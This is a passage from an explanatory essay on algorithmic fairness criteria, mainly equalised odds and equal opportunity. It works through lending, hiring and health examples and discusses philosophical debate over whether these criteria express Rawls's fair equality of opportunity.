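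Better prediction also widens the gap in approval rates between the groups, which some supporters of the rule may not want. Under equalised odds, this gap equals the gap in base rates multiplied by the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. McNamara (2019) points this out in *Equalized Odds Implies Partially Equalized Outcomes Under Realistic Assumptions*, and it follows from the earlier formula for approval rates. In the lending example, the base rates are 30 percentage points apart, and equalised odds with the original classifier leaves a gap in approval rates of about 12 points. With the better data on Group B, the gap would be 18 points, and with perfect prediction it would be the full 30. A lender that responds to the incentive will make fewer mistakes about creditworthy people in both groups, but its approvals will reflect more of the underlying inequality.

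### Profiling and wealth can produce identical statistics

To show how much an oblivious criterion can miss, Hardt and colleagues also construct two situations that look identical to an auditor who has only labels, groups and scores.

In the first case, repayment rates differ between two groups, and the lender knows each applicant's financial record and something like the language they speak at home. The financial record is related to group membership only through repayment, while the language reveals the applicant's group. The most accurate score uses both, so an applicant's group raises or lowers their score. A score based only on the financial record would satisfy equalised odds.

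In the second situation, the chance of repaying depends only on wealth, and one group is wealthier than the other. The most accurate score is wealth alone. This score does not use group membership, but it violates equalised odds. To satisfy the rule, the lender has to add points for members of the poorer group and deduct points for members of the richer one.

The construction needs only a little algebra. Let G be +1 for half the applicants and −1 for the other half, and suppose that 88% of the first group and 12% of the second would repay. In the first situation the financial record X follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on +1 for repayers and on −1 for defaulters. The best score is R = X + G, and the chance of repaying works out as

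P(repay) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2R)).

In the second situation, Hardt and colleagues give wealth the same distribution within each group as R had in the first situation, and relate it to repayment by the same formula. Each combination of label, group and score therefore occurs equally often in both situations.

An applicant from the +1 group who scores 1.5 has about a 95% chance of repaying, and one from the −1 group who scores −0.5 has about a 27% chance. In the first situation, they have identical financial records, with X = 0.5, and their scores differ only because of their groups. In the second, one applicant is richer than the other. In either situation, subtracting G from the score makes it satisfy equalised odds and gives both applicants 0.5. This removes profiling in the first situation, but in the second it gives the same score to two people with different wealth and risk.

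No test that uses only labels, groups and scores can tell these situations apart. That includes calibration, since both original scores are calibrated. Adding the features helps only if someone knows what they mean and what causes what. Hardt and colleagues conclude that their rule can't prove a system fair or unfair, and they recommend using it to find possible problems that need investigation.

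They also assume that the auditor knows every rate exactly. In practice, rates for small groups are uncertain, and Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, finds that in small groups standard measures often show violations that are only noise. If an auditor estimated Group B's true positive rate of 50% from 30 repayers, the margin of error would be about 18 percentage points in either direction.

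### One threshold can produce unequal error rates

Corbett-Davies and Goel's main objection is that error rates differ between groups even when a lender holds everyone to the same standard. The lender in the earlier example could be applying a single standard. Suppose it knows each applicant's true chance of repaying and approves everyone whose chance is at least 50%.

| Chance of repaying | Group A applicants | Group B applicants | Decision |
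|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 48 | 6 | Approve |
| 60% | 8 | 16 | Approve |
| 30% | 38 | 36 | Refuse |
| 10% | 6 | 42 | Refuse |

On average, these decisions give the same results as before, with true positive rates of 80% and 50%. The lender treats any two people alike if they have the same chance of repaying. The rates differ because most of Group A's repayers are safe applicants with a 90% chance of repaying, while many of Group B's repayers look risky beforehand.

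Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. Whether a lender applies a double standard depends on how it treats people close to the threshold, but an error rate also counts everyone far from it. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) describes the same problem in an older test, which compares how often each group's approved borrowers repay. A higher repayment rate in one group suggests that the lender demanded more of that group. In the example, the lender used the same threshold for everyone, and 86% of approved borrowers in Group A repay, compared with 68% in Group B. The older test would therefore suggest discrimination against Group A, while the true positive rates suggest discrimination against Group B. Simoiu and colleagues found that infra-marginality could also make the older test misleading in real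 data on 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina.

To satisfy the equal opportunity criterion, the lender must stop holding both groups to the same standard. With this score, the lender can meet the criterion with the fewest mistakes by refusing the eight people in Group A who have a 60% chance of repaying and approving 22 of the 36 people in Group B who have a 30% chance. The true positive rate is then 72% in both groups. Mistakes rise from 42 to about 52, and about 15 of the 22 extra borrowers in Group B default.

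Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that such changes can hurt both groups. In their Broward County example, 25% is the right detention threshold if society is willing to detain four people to prevent one more violent crime. Equalising the rates of wrongful detention with the least overall harm would require thresholds of 17% for white defendants and 31% for Black defendants. (One sentence in the paper swaps these numbers, but the rest of the argument makes the intended order clear.) White defendants with risks between 17% and 25% would go to jail even though society had decided to tolerate those risks. Black communities would suffer more violent crime, assuming most of it happens within communities.

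An error rate can also improve while a group's situation gets worse. Suppose prosecutors start enforcing minor drug laws mainly against black people, and courts release all the new defendants because their risk of violence is low. The number of people wrongly detained stays the same, but the number of defendants who would not reoffend rises, so the rate of wrongful detention among black defendants falls.

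Corbett-Davies and Goel prefer that decision makers estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and treat people with similar risks similarly. They allow exceptions, such as when a bank uses different standards for different groups to improve the long-run distribution of wealth. In a much longer version of the paper, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) extend the criticism to most formal definitions of fairness. They find that these typically lead to strongly Pareto-dominated policies, meaning that decision makers with quite different priorities would all prefer some other available policy.

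The objection convincingly shows that a gap in true positive rates does not prove a double standard. But a person's "true" risk depends on which facts the lender considers, and Corbett-Davies and Goel's own example of redlining shows why this matters. In it, a bank scores applicants only by neighbourhood, ignoring income and credit history. Within each neighbourhood, black and white applicants default equally often, so the score is calibrated, and the bank applies one threshold to everyone. Yet it refuses nearly all black applicants, including many whom a fuller assessment would have approved. Their true positive rate would be close to zero, so the equal opportunity criterion would reveal a problem that calibration misses.

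### Are unequal error rates unfair in themselves?

Two philosophers have argued that unequal error rates are never unfair in themselves. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, starts from COMPAS, a commercial score that some American courts use to estimate whether defendants will be rearrested. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who were not rearrested, COMPAS had rated black defendants as higher risk almost twice as often as white ones. Long calls this a difference in false positive rates because he counts a prediction of rearrest as positive. Under the definition given earlier, the positive label is the favourable one, here not being rearrested, so his false positive rate equals one minus the true positive rate. His argument therefore applies directly to the equal opportunity criterion.

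He asks readers to imagine a teacher marking essays for two classes. In Class 1, 20 students deserve an A and 10 deserve a B. In Class 2 the numbers are reversed. The teacher gives 10 Bs in Class 1 and 20 in Class 2, and in both classes 80% of the Bs are correct. So in Class 1, 2 of the 20 students who deserved an A (10%) get a B. In Class 2, 4 of the 10 (40%) do. One of those four complains that being in Class 2 made him four times as likely to get the wrong grade.

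Long thinks the student can complain about the mistake but not about how the teacher treated his class. She would have marked the same essay the same way in Class 1, where a B would also have had a 20% chance of being wrong. The student therefore has no reason to wish he had been in Class 1. Long argues that if a difference between groups gives nobody a reason to prefer being in the other group, nobody can complain that it is unfair, so the difference alone isn't unfair.

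He adds that equalising the rates can require absurd changes. The teacher would have to raise grades in Class 2 or lower them in Class 1. If officials used COMPAS to give cash to people at high risk of rearrest, equalising the rates would mean making the money harder for black defendants to get.

Long also thinks that the name "equality of opportunity" makes the rule look more attractive than it is. Suppose a caving trip is safe only for people under six feet tall, and the organisers know who qualifies but can't take them all. Fairness requires a lottery in which every qualified person, man or woman, has the same chance. A lender doesn't know who is qualified. It can equalise the chances of creditworthy people across groups only by using different thresholds for different groups, which usually increases the total harm from mistakes. Long would allow different thresholds where a mistake does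 more harm to members of one group, as he thinks pretrial detention probably does to black defendants. He also accepts that a high rate of wrongful detention can damage a community. In both cases the justification is the harm, and the unequal rates matter only as far as they contribute to it.

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, also removes differences in base rates. Everyone in his example gets a coin labelled with its probability of landing heads and is randomly assigned to one of two rooms. An algorithm predicts heads whenever the labelled probability is above one half. In Room A, 12 people have coins labelled 0.75 and 8 have coins labelled 0.125. In Room B, 10 people have coins labelled 0.6 and 10 have coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads at their labelled rates, 10 people in each room get heads.

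The algorithm correctly predicts heads for nine of those 10 people in Room A, but for only six in Room B. Its false positive rates are 30% and 40%, and its positive predictive values are 75% and 60%. It satisfies calibration within groups but violates the other 10 statistical criteria that Hedden considers. Yet it makes the best possible predictions without considering which room a person is in. Hedden concludes that none of those 10 criteria is necessary for fairness, though violating one may still be evidence of unfairness. If using an algorithm has unjust results, he adds, the best remedy may be to change the tax system or how people act on the predictions, rather than the predictions themselves.

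Hedden acknowledges that rooms are not like races. Rooms have no history of oppression, and they don't influence what people do or what their records contain. Most published replies start from this difference. In *People are not coins*, Hertweck (2023) reports that she and three colleagues consider predictions about coins and people morally distinct. A credit score judges one person from data about others, whereas a coin's label describes only that coin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* summarises several more replies, including Seth Lazar and Jake Stone's argument that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its designers could improve it without unreasonable burdens on others. Their reasons depend on past injustice, so they would not apply to Hedden's rooms.

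David Gray Grant's reply, which the encyclopedia also describes, is also a problem for Long. Disadvantaged people often have fewer of the features that predict good outcomes, so a poor person who would repay has trouble proving it. Grant calls this evidentiary unfairness. Long's student would have handed in the same essay in either class, but a creditworthy person from a poor neighbourhood might well have had a stronger application if she had grown up in a richer one. She therefore has a reason to wish she had belonged to the other group. Long could answer that the unfairness lies in her upbringing and that the lender isn't responsible for it. That may be right about blame, but she could still have a complaint about being judged on such evidence.

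Other critics question whether calibration deserves special status. Lily Hu (2025) points out that everyone belongs to many groups. An imperfect score may be calibrated between black and white people but not between all the other groups, so we can't say it means the same thing for everyone. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, observes that people don't regard every uncalibrated judgement in ordinary hiring as unfair bias. He sees no reason to hold algorithms to a different standard, and would in principle allow corrections for unequal error rates.

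A middle position treats error rates as evidence. Deborah Hellman (2020) thinks fairness requires giving false positives and false negatives the same relative weight in every group. If the ratio of false positives to false negatives differs between groups, that suggests someone has weighed them differently for different groups, but it doesn't prove it, because the ratio also depends on base rates. Boris Babic and Zoë Johnson King (2025) likewise treat such differences as prima facie evidence that a decision maker doesn't care equally about the groups. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025), a chapter for a 2026 collection, Narayanan doubts that the dispute matters much. He thinks the statistical properties of algorithms are at best loosely connected to what happens to people, and would study the organisations that use algorithms.

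Long and Hedden show that unequal error rates alone don't make a decision unfair, but Hardt and colleagues had not claimed that unequal error rates prove unfairness. The replies defend a narrower claim, about groups whose members find it harder, because of past injustice, to show that they are qualified. The examples about essays and coins don't refute that claim.

### When the label is wrong

Everything so far assumes that the label measures what it should, but Hardt and colleagues warn that it may not. In the best-known example, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial algorithm of a type that American health systems use to choose patients for extra help. At the same risk score, black patients were considerably sicker than white patients. Correcting the disparity would have raised the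 share of black patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The algorithm predicted patients' costs, and its users treated high cost as a sign of great need. But the health system spent less on black patients because they had less access to care, so their costs understated their need. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025) notes that the algorithm predicted costs equally well for black and white patients.

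An invented example shows why equalised odds can't detect such an error. Suppose two groups each have 100 patients, of whom 50 need extra care. In the first group, 40 of those 50 have high costs. In the second, only 20 do, because the other 30 have trouble getting treatment. Nobody else has high costs. An algorithm that perfectly predicts high costs selects 40 people from the first group and 20 from the second. Measured against the cost label, its true positive rate is 100% and its false positive rate is zero in both groups, so it satisfies equalised odds. Yet it selects 80% of the patients who need extra care in the first group and only 40% in the second.

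Calibration fails in the same way, because an auditor would check the scores against the same faulty label. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that their policy of treating similar risks alike has this problem too. For example, they note that if police arrest black people more often than white people for the same minor offences, a model that predicts arrests will overstate black defendants' risk of offending. They suggest predicting arrests for violent crimes instead, since researchers believe data on those arrests are less distorted.

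Changing the label worked well in the health case. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that the manufacturer confirmed the bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients, then worked with the researchers on a label that combined predicted costs with predicted health. The new label reduced the bias by 86% on one measure. The original study examined one algorithm at one academic medical centre, and its authors cautioned that other systems might differ, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026).

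Obermeyer and colleagues could find the error because they could compare costs with a second measure of need, the patients' actual illnesses. A lender rarely has such a second measure. It can see whether a borrower repaid, but it has no record of whether the same person would have repaid a cheaper loan.

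## Is equalised odds a version of Rawls's principle?

Much of the argument over whether equalised odds is a form of fair equality of opportunity (FEO) depends on whether people are responsible for what the label records. They may not be, even when the label correctly records who would repay a loan or do a job well. *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) makes the fullest case that equalised odds is a form of FEO. It applies to classifiers a formula that economists use to study equality of opportunity in whole populations. Arif Khan and colleagues (2022) rejected the result as a misreading of Rawls, but researchers still rely on the 2018 paper. Ferrara (2026), for example, cited it as the moral grounding for the equal opportunity criterion.

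### The economists' formula

Economists who study equality of opportunity sort the causes of people's success into circumstance and effort. Circumstance is everything people are not responsible for, such as their parents' class. Effort is a technical term for everything that may justify unequal outcomes. When economists write Rawls's principle in these terms, effort includes native talent, because Rawls lets talent affect who gets the better positions. Heidari and colleagues acknowledge that this is controversial, and they leave the division between circumstance and effort to stakeholders and democratic debate.

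For a policy φ, write F^φ(u | c, e) for the share of people with circumstance c and effort e whose utility is no higher than u. The policy satisfies the Rawlsian condition if, for every effort level e and any two circumstances c and c′,

F^φ(· | c, e) = F^φ(· | c′, e).

The condition requires that, among people at the same effort level, the distribution of utility is the same for every circumstance. Two people who make the same effort can still fare differently because of luck, but luck must not favour people from any one background. The condition assumes that we can compare effort between people from different backgrounds, and that neither their circumstances nor the policy influences how much effort they make.

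Heidari and colleagues take the formula from *Equality of opportunity and luck* (Lefranc, Pistolesi and Trannoy, 2009), which treats luck separately from effort and circumstance. Lefranc and colleagues think equality of opportunity probably requires luck in finding a job, for example, to be unrelated to ethnic origin, but doesn't require anyone to remove that luck. Their general test is weaker than equal distributions, since opportunities count as equal unless everyone would prefer the prospects attached to one background. Two backgrounds with different income distributions can therefore pass the test, because one might bring higher but riskier pay. But everyone who wants a loan prefers a better chance of getting it, so for yes/no decisions like this the test requires equal chances.

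Lefranc and colleagues applied their test to French household incomes between 1979 and 2000, with father's occupation as the circumstance, and found that inequality of opportunity tended to fall. They compared incomes, which depend on schooling, hiring and much else. Heidari and colleagues replaced income with the outcome of a single decision.

### How the formula becomes equalised odds

In Heidari and colleagues' translation, the classifier is the policy and group membership is the circumstance. Effort becomes D, the utility a person ought to receive based only on what they are accountable for. A is the utility they actually receive. The difference, U = A − D, is what they gain or lose through the classifier's errors. Heidari and colleagues choose to equalise U because every imperfect classifier gives some people more than they are due and others less. On their account, fairness requires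 that people who are due the same utility have the same prospects of gain or loss, whatever their group.

In lending, suppose that approval is worth 1 and refusal 0, so that A = Ŷ. Suppose also that people who would repay are due a loan and people who would default are not, so that D = Y. U then takes these values:

| | Approved (A = 1) | Refused (A = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay (D = 1) | 0 | −1 |
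| Would default (D = 0) | 1 | 0 |

The Rawlsian condition compares people with the same D, which here means the same label. Among repayers, U is −1 for those the lender refuses and 0 for the rest, so its distribution is the same in both groups only if the lender refuses the same share of repayers in each. The true positive rates must therefore be equal. Among defaulters, U is 1 for those the lender approves and 0 for the rest, so the false positive rates must be equal too. These two requirements are equalised odds, and any lender that meets them also satisfies the Rawlsian condition. The lender in the earlier example breaks the condition, because U is −1 for 20% of the repayers in Group A and for 50% in Group B. Leaving out the comparison among defaulters gives the equal opportunity criterion.

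Demographic parity follows from the same formula if we assume that all applicants are equally deserving, so that D = 1 for everyone. The condition then compares the whole of one group with the whole of the other. U is −1 for anyone the lender refuses, so the lender must refuse the same share of both groups. On this account, people who argue about equalised odds and demographic parity may be disagreeing about whether an applicant who would default has a weaker claim to a loan.

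The paper's illustration of demographic parity is less successful. It describes an invasive medical examination that benefits people who have a disease and harms people who do not, and supposes that all patients equally deserve the right decision. The benefit then depends on whether the decision is correct, so equalising it would equalise accuracy, not the share of each group that is examined. Heidari and colleagues derive equal accuracy separately and criticise it because it treats errors that help people, such as predicting a higher salary than an employee deserves, the same as errors that hurt them, such as predicting a lower one.

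Heidari and colleagues acknowledge that the derivation of equalised odds depends on setting D = Y. Anyone who measures fairness by equalised odds therefore implicitly assumes that people with the same label are equally deserving. They warn that labels reflect at best the current state of affairs, which past injustice may have shaped. They would accept equalised odds as a test of equal opportunity only after someone had examined that assumption for the case at hand. They do not recommend any existing criterion for general use, and they propose their own measure, based on the average utility of the worst-off group.

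### Roemer's rule compares ranks

Circumstances also influence how much effort people make. The Rawlsian condition rules this out by assumption, but luck egalitarians try to correct for it. They hold that inequalities are fair only when they result from people's responsible choices. The economist John Roemer, in *Epistemological Issues in the Theory of Equality of Opportunity*, divides society into types, each made up of people in roughly the same circumstances. He measures a person's effort by rank within that person's type. If π is the rank, running from 0 to 1, his rule requires for every π and any two types c and c′ that

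F^φ(· | c, π) = F^φ(· | c′, π).

Heidari and colleagues give an example in which years of education count as effort and sex is the circumstance.

| | Years of education | Rank among applicants of the same sex |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 5 | 1st |
| Anna | 3 | 2nd |
| Ben | 7 | 1st |
| Bob | 5 | 2nd |

The Rawlsian condition requires the same job prospects for Alice and Bob, who both have five years of education, so an employer could not prefer Bob because he is a man. Roemer's rule requires the same prospects for Alice and Ben, who rank first among women and men respectively, and for Anna and Bob, who rank second. Bob may therefore get a worse job than Alice despite having the same education. Roemer argues that the distribution of effort within a type is a fact about the type, so no individual should gain or lose by it. If women generally get less schooling than men, five years of education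 indicates more effort by Alice than by Bob.

When the job itself is the benefit, Roemer's rule also implies demographic parity. People at the same rank have the same chance of a job whatever their type, so averaging over the ranks gives every type the same overall chance.

Using ranks has the advantage that nobody has to split an achievement into effort and circumstance. In their 2021 paper, Arif Khan and colleagues imagine a gifted child born into a circus family. The family encourages the child's talent for acrobatics, so the child practises harder, which brings more encouragement. Nobody could work out how much of the resulting skill came from effort and how much from being born into a circus. But the paper also points out that ranks don't always settle whom to choose. If there is only one job, Roemer's rule puts Alice and Ben level and gives the employer no way to choose between them.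 Employers also need people who are qualified now, and banks need borrowers who will repay, but someone who would have been qualified in better circumstances may be unable to do the job.

### Why the paper connects equal predictive value with Roemer

Heidari and colleagues also derive equal predictive value, by swapping the roles of the prediction and the label. They set D = Ŷ, so that what people are due depends on the classifier's prediction, and A = Y, so that what benefits or harms them is the actual outcome. Among people with the same prediction, the share with the favourable label must then be the same in every group. The Rawlsian condition doesn't allow D to depend on the policy, as it does here, but Roemer's rule allows the policy to influence effort, so they present equal predictive value as a luck egalitarian criterion.

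Each substitution needs a moral defence. Heidari and colleagues cite drink-driving to justify holding people accountable for a predicted risk. The law punishes drunk drivers for the risk they create, although only some cause an accident and chance largely decides which. Their example of a case that fits both substitutions is an online course with a difficult oral exam. Students who fail must wait a year to retake it, so a program predicts from their study behaviour whether they will pass. Passing has value in itself but the prediction does not, and students are plausibly responsible for how they have studied. A fair program would then be one whose "pass" predictions come true equally often for students of every race. Lending fits poorly, because the applicant wants the loan and not just an accurate forecast.

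The proof also contains a questionable step. It treats a yes/no prediction as producing only two ranks, and a favourable prediction as the same rank in every group. But the lender in the earlier example approves the top 56% of Group A and the top 22% of Group B, so someone 40% of the way down their group's ranking gets a loan in Group A and a refusal in Group B. Roemer's rule compares these two people with each other, while equal predictive value compares each of them with others who received the same decision. The derivation works only if approval counts as one rank, however many people in a group share it, which is quite different from Roemer's idea of correcting for a group's disadvantages.

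### Fair contests and fair life chances

In 2022, Arif Khan and colleagues distinguished two principles within equality of opportunity. The first is fair contests, which are open to all and decided on relevant merit. The second is fair life chances, which require that morally arbitrary facts not affect people's prospects of success over a lifetime. Rawls's fair equality of opportunity is about life chances. Equalised odds compares people at the moment of a decision, when their labels are already fixed, so at most it can make that one contest fair. Heidari and colleagues had already written that substantive equality of opportunity, under which they place Rawls's version, requires fair access to qualifications, but their formula for classifiers doesn't include how people become qualified.

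Arif Khan and colleagues classify equalised odds as "formal-plus", a term they take from Fishkin. Fishkin returned to Williams's warrior society and asked what would follow if the test for warriors predicted performance badly. A real test's errors might differ between groups. The SAT, an American college entrance test, may overestimate students who could afford a lot of preparation and underestimate those who could not. Formal equality as Fishkin describes it has no remedy for this, but formal-plus equality would give bonus points to people the test underestimates, until its errors no longer depend on group membership.

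The 2022 paper classifies four doctrines by whether they concern contests or life chances and whether they deal with the past or the future.

| Doctrine | Concerned with | Direction | What selectors should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | One contest | Backward | Measure past performance accurately |
| Formal-plus | One contest | Forward | Estimate future performance accurately for every group |
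| Luck egalitarian | Life chances | Backward | Correct for past circumstances, then reward effort |
| Rawls's FEO | Life chances | Forward | Equalise the future prospects of equally talented people |

College admissions show the difference between luck egalitarian and Rawlsian equality of opportunity. Suppose two applicants from different groups are at the same percentile of their own group's scores, and one group scores lower because of worse circumstances. A luck egalitarian college following Roemer would admit both and do nothing more. A Rawlsian college would also give the disadvantaged student tutoring and a scholarship, because otherwise she would have to work much harder than the other student to do equally well. Equalised odds concerns only who gets in, so it does not require any such support.

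Arif Khan and colleagues accept how Heidari and colleagues describe Roemer's rule and apply it to prediction, but they reject the claim that equalised odds, demographic parity and equal accuracy are versions of FEO. They also deny that FEO involves comparing absolute amounts of effort across people. This second criticism seems less important, since native talent is by definition something that class has not yet influenced. It is stronger for willingness to make an effort, which Rawls admits depends partly on family.

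The formal-plus label does not quite fit equalised odds either. The single-threshold lender in the earlier example knew every applicant's true chance of repaying. It underrated nobody, so there was no reason for bonus points, yet the two groups' true positive rates were 80% and 50%. Equalising them raised mistakes from 42 to about 52, whereas Fishkin wants bonus points to make predictions more accurate. The equal opportunity criterion therefore matches formal-plus equality when the gap in error rates comes from a test that misjudges one group, and may conflict with it when the gap has another cause. This is a problem for Arif Khan and colleagues' classification, but it doesn't bring equalised odds closer to Rawls.

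### What changed between 2021 and 2022

In 2021 the same three authors had listed equalised odds and demographic parity among the criteria that codify Rawls's principle. They already understood the principle to be about developing people's talents from childhood, but they reported that computer scientists had reinterpreted it as a rule for competitions. Under this rule, selectors should judge candidates by talent and motivation and ignore qualifications that reflect an unequal start. If talent and motivation are equally common in every group, each group should then have the same success rate.

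That argument leads to demographic parity rather than equalised odds, because equalised odds allows success rates to differ whenever base rates do. If fewer people in one group have the favourable label because of unequal schooling, a classifier can satisfy equalised odds and still reward the advantages that selectors should ignore under the reinterpreted principle.

The 2021 paper also had no formal-plus category. It discussed the SAT under formal equality, on the grounds that a test that misjudges some groups fails to measure relevant qualifications. By 2022 the authors had adopted Fishkin's category and moved both the SAT example and equalised odds into it. Their reading of Rawls had hardly changed, but they no longer accepted computer scientists' reinterpretation as a version of his principle. The new position also appears in *Algorithmic fairness continued* (Cohen 2023), a set of slides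 for a New York University course, which lists the belief that equalised odds puts FEO into practice among "misconceptions of Rawls".

### A perfect classifier after unequal training

Suppose 100 rich people and 100 poor people are equally talented and equally willing to work. A certain job requires training, which 80 of the rich people and 40 of the poor people receive. A perfect classifier identifies everyone who can do the job, and an employer hires exactly those people.

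| | Rich | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Equally talented people | 100 | 100 |
| Trained | 80 | 40 |
| Trained people hired | 80 of 80 | 40 of 40 |
| Untrained people hired | 0 of 20 | 0 of 60 |
| Chance of the job, given talent | 80% | 40% |

The true positive rate is 100% and the false positive rate is zero in both classes, so equalised odds holds. So does equal predictive value, since everyone the employer hires can do the job. Yet a talented rich person is twice as likely to get the job as an equally talented poor one, which fair equality of opportunity rules out.

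An imperfect classifier would reduce the gap but not remove it. By the earlier formula for approval rates, a classifier that satisfies equalised odds with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% would give rich people a 68% chance of the job and poor people a 44% chance. As long as training is this unequal, no useful classifier can satisfy equalised odds and also give equally talented people equal chances.

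Heidari and colleagues can reasonably reply that D should be the same for all 200 people in the example, since they are all equally talented and willing. Their derivation set D = Y, which would mean that untrained people deserve the job less. But class influenced who got the training, so setting D = Y here breaks their own requirement that circumstances must not affect what people are due. If the training took place in childhood, Roemer would not hold anyone responsible for missing it, because children have not reached what he calls the age of moral consent. Lefranc and colleagues, who supplied the formula, report that almost all writers on the subject want full compensation for luck in social background. If D is the same for everyone, the formula requires equal hiring rates, and the split of 80 to 40 violates it.

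So the formula can express Rawls's objection, provided we compare people by talent and willingness instead of by label. But accepting this reply means giving up most of the claim that equalised odds is Rawlsian. Equalised odds would be Rawlsian only in a society where class had no influence on who became qualified, and there FEO would already be mostly achieved.

A more limited connection remains, because people's prospects depend both on whether they become qualified and on whether selectors recognise that they are. Suppose the employer refused half of the trained poor people by mistake. A talented poor person's chance would then fall from 40% to 20%, and the equal opportunity criterion would detect the problem. This is useful, but it covers only the second stage, and Rawls was mainly concerned with the first.

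Arif Khan and colleagues can add that equal hiring rates would be a poor remedy. To fill the same 120 jobs, the employer would have to hire 60 people from each class, turning away 20 trained rich people and taking on 20 untrained poor people who could not yet do the work. Dividing the 120 training places equally would be much better. Each class would then have 60 trained people, and the same classifier would hire all of them, which would satisfy both equalised odds and FEO.

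Their account is less helpful to an employer who has no control over training places. The hiring is already fair by formal-plus standards, because the classifier underrates nobody. Their 2021 paper describes a law firm that accepts every certified paralegal as a candidate, chooses by lottery whom to interview, and trains the people it hires. A similar lottery here would spread jobs more evenly among people who already had the basic training, but it would still exclude 60 of the 100 poor people. To do more, the employer would have to hire untrained people for their talent and pay to train them. Rawls did not address whether an employer owes them that, since he wrote his principles for a society's main institutions.

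### Fair equality of chances

Loi, Herlitz and Heidari (2023) take a middle position in *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions*. They keep the formula but do not present equalised odds as a form of FEO. The principle they defend is for procedures that, like criminal trials, are imperfect in Rawls's sense. Two of them had worked on the 2018 paper, but they posted a first version of this one in September 2019, so it was not a retreat in response to the 2022 criticism.

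Their principle uses three quantities. J, the justifier, is whatever makes unequal outcomes just, which might be need, responsibility or contribution, depending on one's theory of justice. U is the benefit or harm that people receive. G is membership of a socially salient group, meaning one that affects how people treat each other in many areas of life. A procedure satisfies fair equality of chances if, for every value j of the justifier and any two groups g and g′,

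E(U | g, j) = E(U | g′, j),

where E is the average, or expected, value. Equally deserving people must have the same expected benefit whichever salient group they belong to.

The principle separates injustice from unfairness. Every conviction of an innocent person is unjust. But if a court convicted innocent people born on even dates more often than those born on odd dates, Loi and colleagues would not call it unfair for that reason, because birth dates have no social importance. If it convicts 30% of innocent black men and 20% of innocent white men, they consider the procedure unfair, even if the cause is not race itself but something reliably correlated with it. They answer Long's and Hedden's examples in the same way, because the school classes and rooms in them have no social importance either.

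Setting J = Y and letting U be the decision gives equalised odds, as before. Loi and colleagues apply this to a city that pays families to keep children in school. If the payments should go to all the children who would otherwise drop out, and to no one else, then dropping out is the justifier and the payment is the benefit. Among children who would drop out, the chance of a payment must be the same for every race, and likewise among children who would stay. Loi and colleagues admit that if black children drop out more often, white recipients will on average need the payments less than black recipients.

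If the decision is the justifier and the label is the benefit, the result is equal predictive value, but a convincing example is harder to find. Loi and colleagues imagine a company that lets amateurs drive Formula 1 cars and advises the riskier ones not to race. They must assume that drivers who ignore the warning have no moral claim to survive and that survival is the only benefit that counts. They call this moral theory unusual and say they chose it to show that the case is logically possible.

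Loi and colleagues claim only that fair equality of chances is necessary for a fair procedure. It could hardly be sufficient, because a lottery always satisfies it, even if most of the winners deserve nothing. Applying the principle also requires a theory of justice to supply J, and that choice determines whether the hiring in the training example is fair. If the ability to do the job justifies getting it, the employer's hiring passes, because everyone with the ability gets a job and nobody else does. If only talent and willingness justify it, as Rawls holds, the same hiring fails, with expected benefits of 0.8 for the rich and 0.4 for the poor. Loi and colleagues concede that real data may never contain a label that matches the right justifier. An employer who accepted Rawls's view would need to know how talented each applicant was before any schooling or training, and personnel records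 do not contain that.

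## Can Rawls's principle itself be written as a constraint?

In *RAWLSNET* (2021), Liu, Shafi and colleagues assume that someone can supply a measure of talent. They write fair equality of opportunity (FEO) as an equation about who ends up in good jobs, then calculate how an earlier decision, such as college admission, would have to change to satisfy it.

Their method sorts the facts about people into three kinds. Justifying features, J, are talent and ambition. Sensitive features, S, include class, race and sex. Everything else, such as test scores and college places, may affect people's chances but doesn't justify inequality by itself. If Q stands for getting a good position, FEO requires that Q be independent of S given J, so that for every combination of values j and s,

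P(Q | j, s) = P(Q | j).

Once we know how talented and ambitious someone is, learning their class should tell us nothing more about their chance of a good job.

Equalised odds has a similar form, but compares people with the same label instead of the same talent. Ferrara uses another condition of this form to test whether a ranking still depends on a protected attribute among people with the same legitimate features, such as education. Using education instead of talent makes the condition much closer to formal equality than to Rawls's principle. Liu and colleagues' version is Rawlsian because of what they include in J.

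### Why the system changes admissions and not hiring

An employer could satisfy the equation by ignoring qualifications, but it would then hire untrained engineers to build bridges. Liu and colleagues want to keep formal equality in hiring, so they change only earlier decisions that affect who gets good jobs. They argue that formal equality applies to jobs, not to college places. Arneson's version of formal equality also covers bank loans, and would probably cover college places. If so, a college could not treat two applicants with the same score differently because of their class.

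RAWLSNET represents the route to a job as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run to each variable from those it directly depends on. Each variable also has a table giving its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables it depends on. The user picks one variable to control, and the system changes only that variable's table.

Here is an invented example, simpler than theirs. A college admits half of the applicants who pass its test and nobody who fails. Graduates have a 70% chance of a good job, whatever their class. Among people who don't go to college, the poor have a 20% chance and the rich have a 30% chance because of family connections.

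| | Rich, talented | Rich, less talented | Poor, talented | Poor, less talented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the test | 80% | 40% | 60% | 20% |
| Admitted, old policy | 40% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Good job, old policy | 46% | 38% | 35% | 25% |
| Admitted, new policy | 40% | 20% | 52% | 36% |
| Good job, new policy | 46% | 38% | 46% | 38% |

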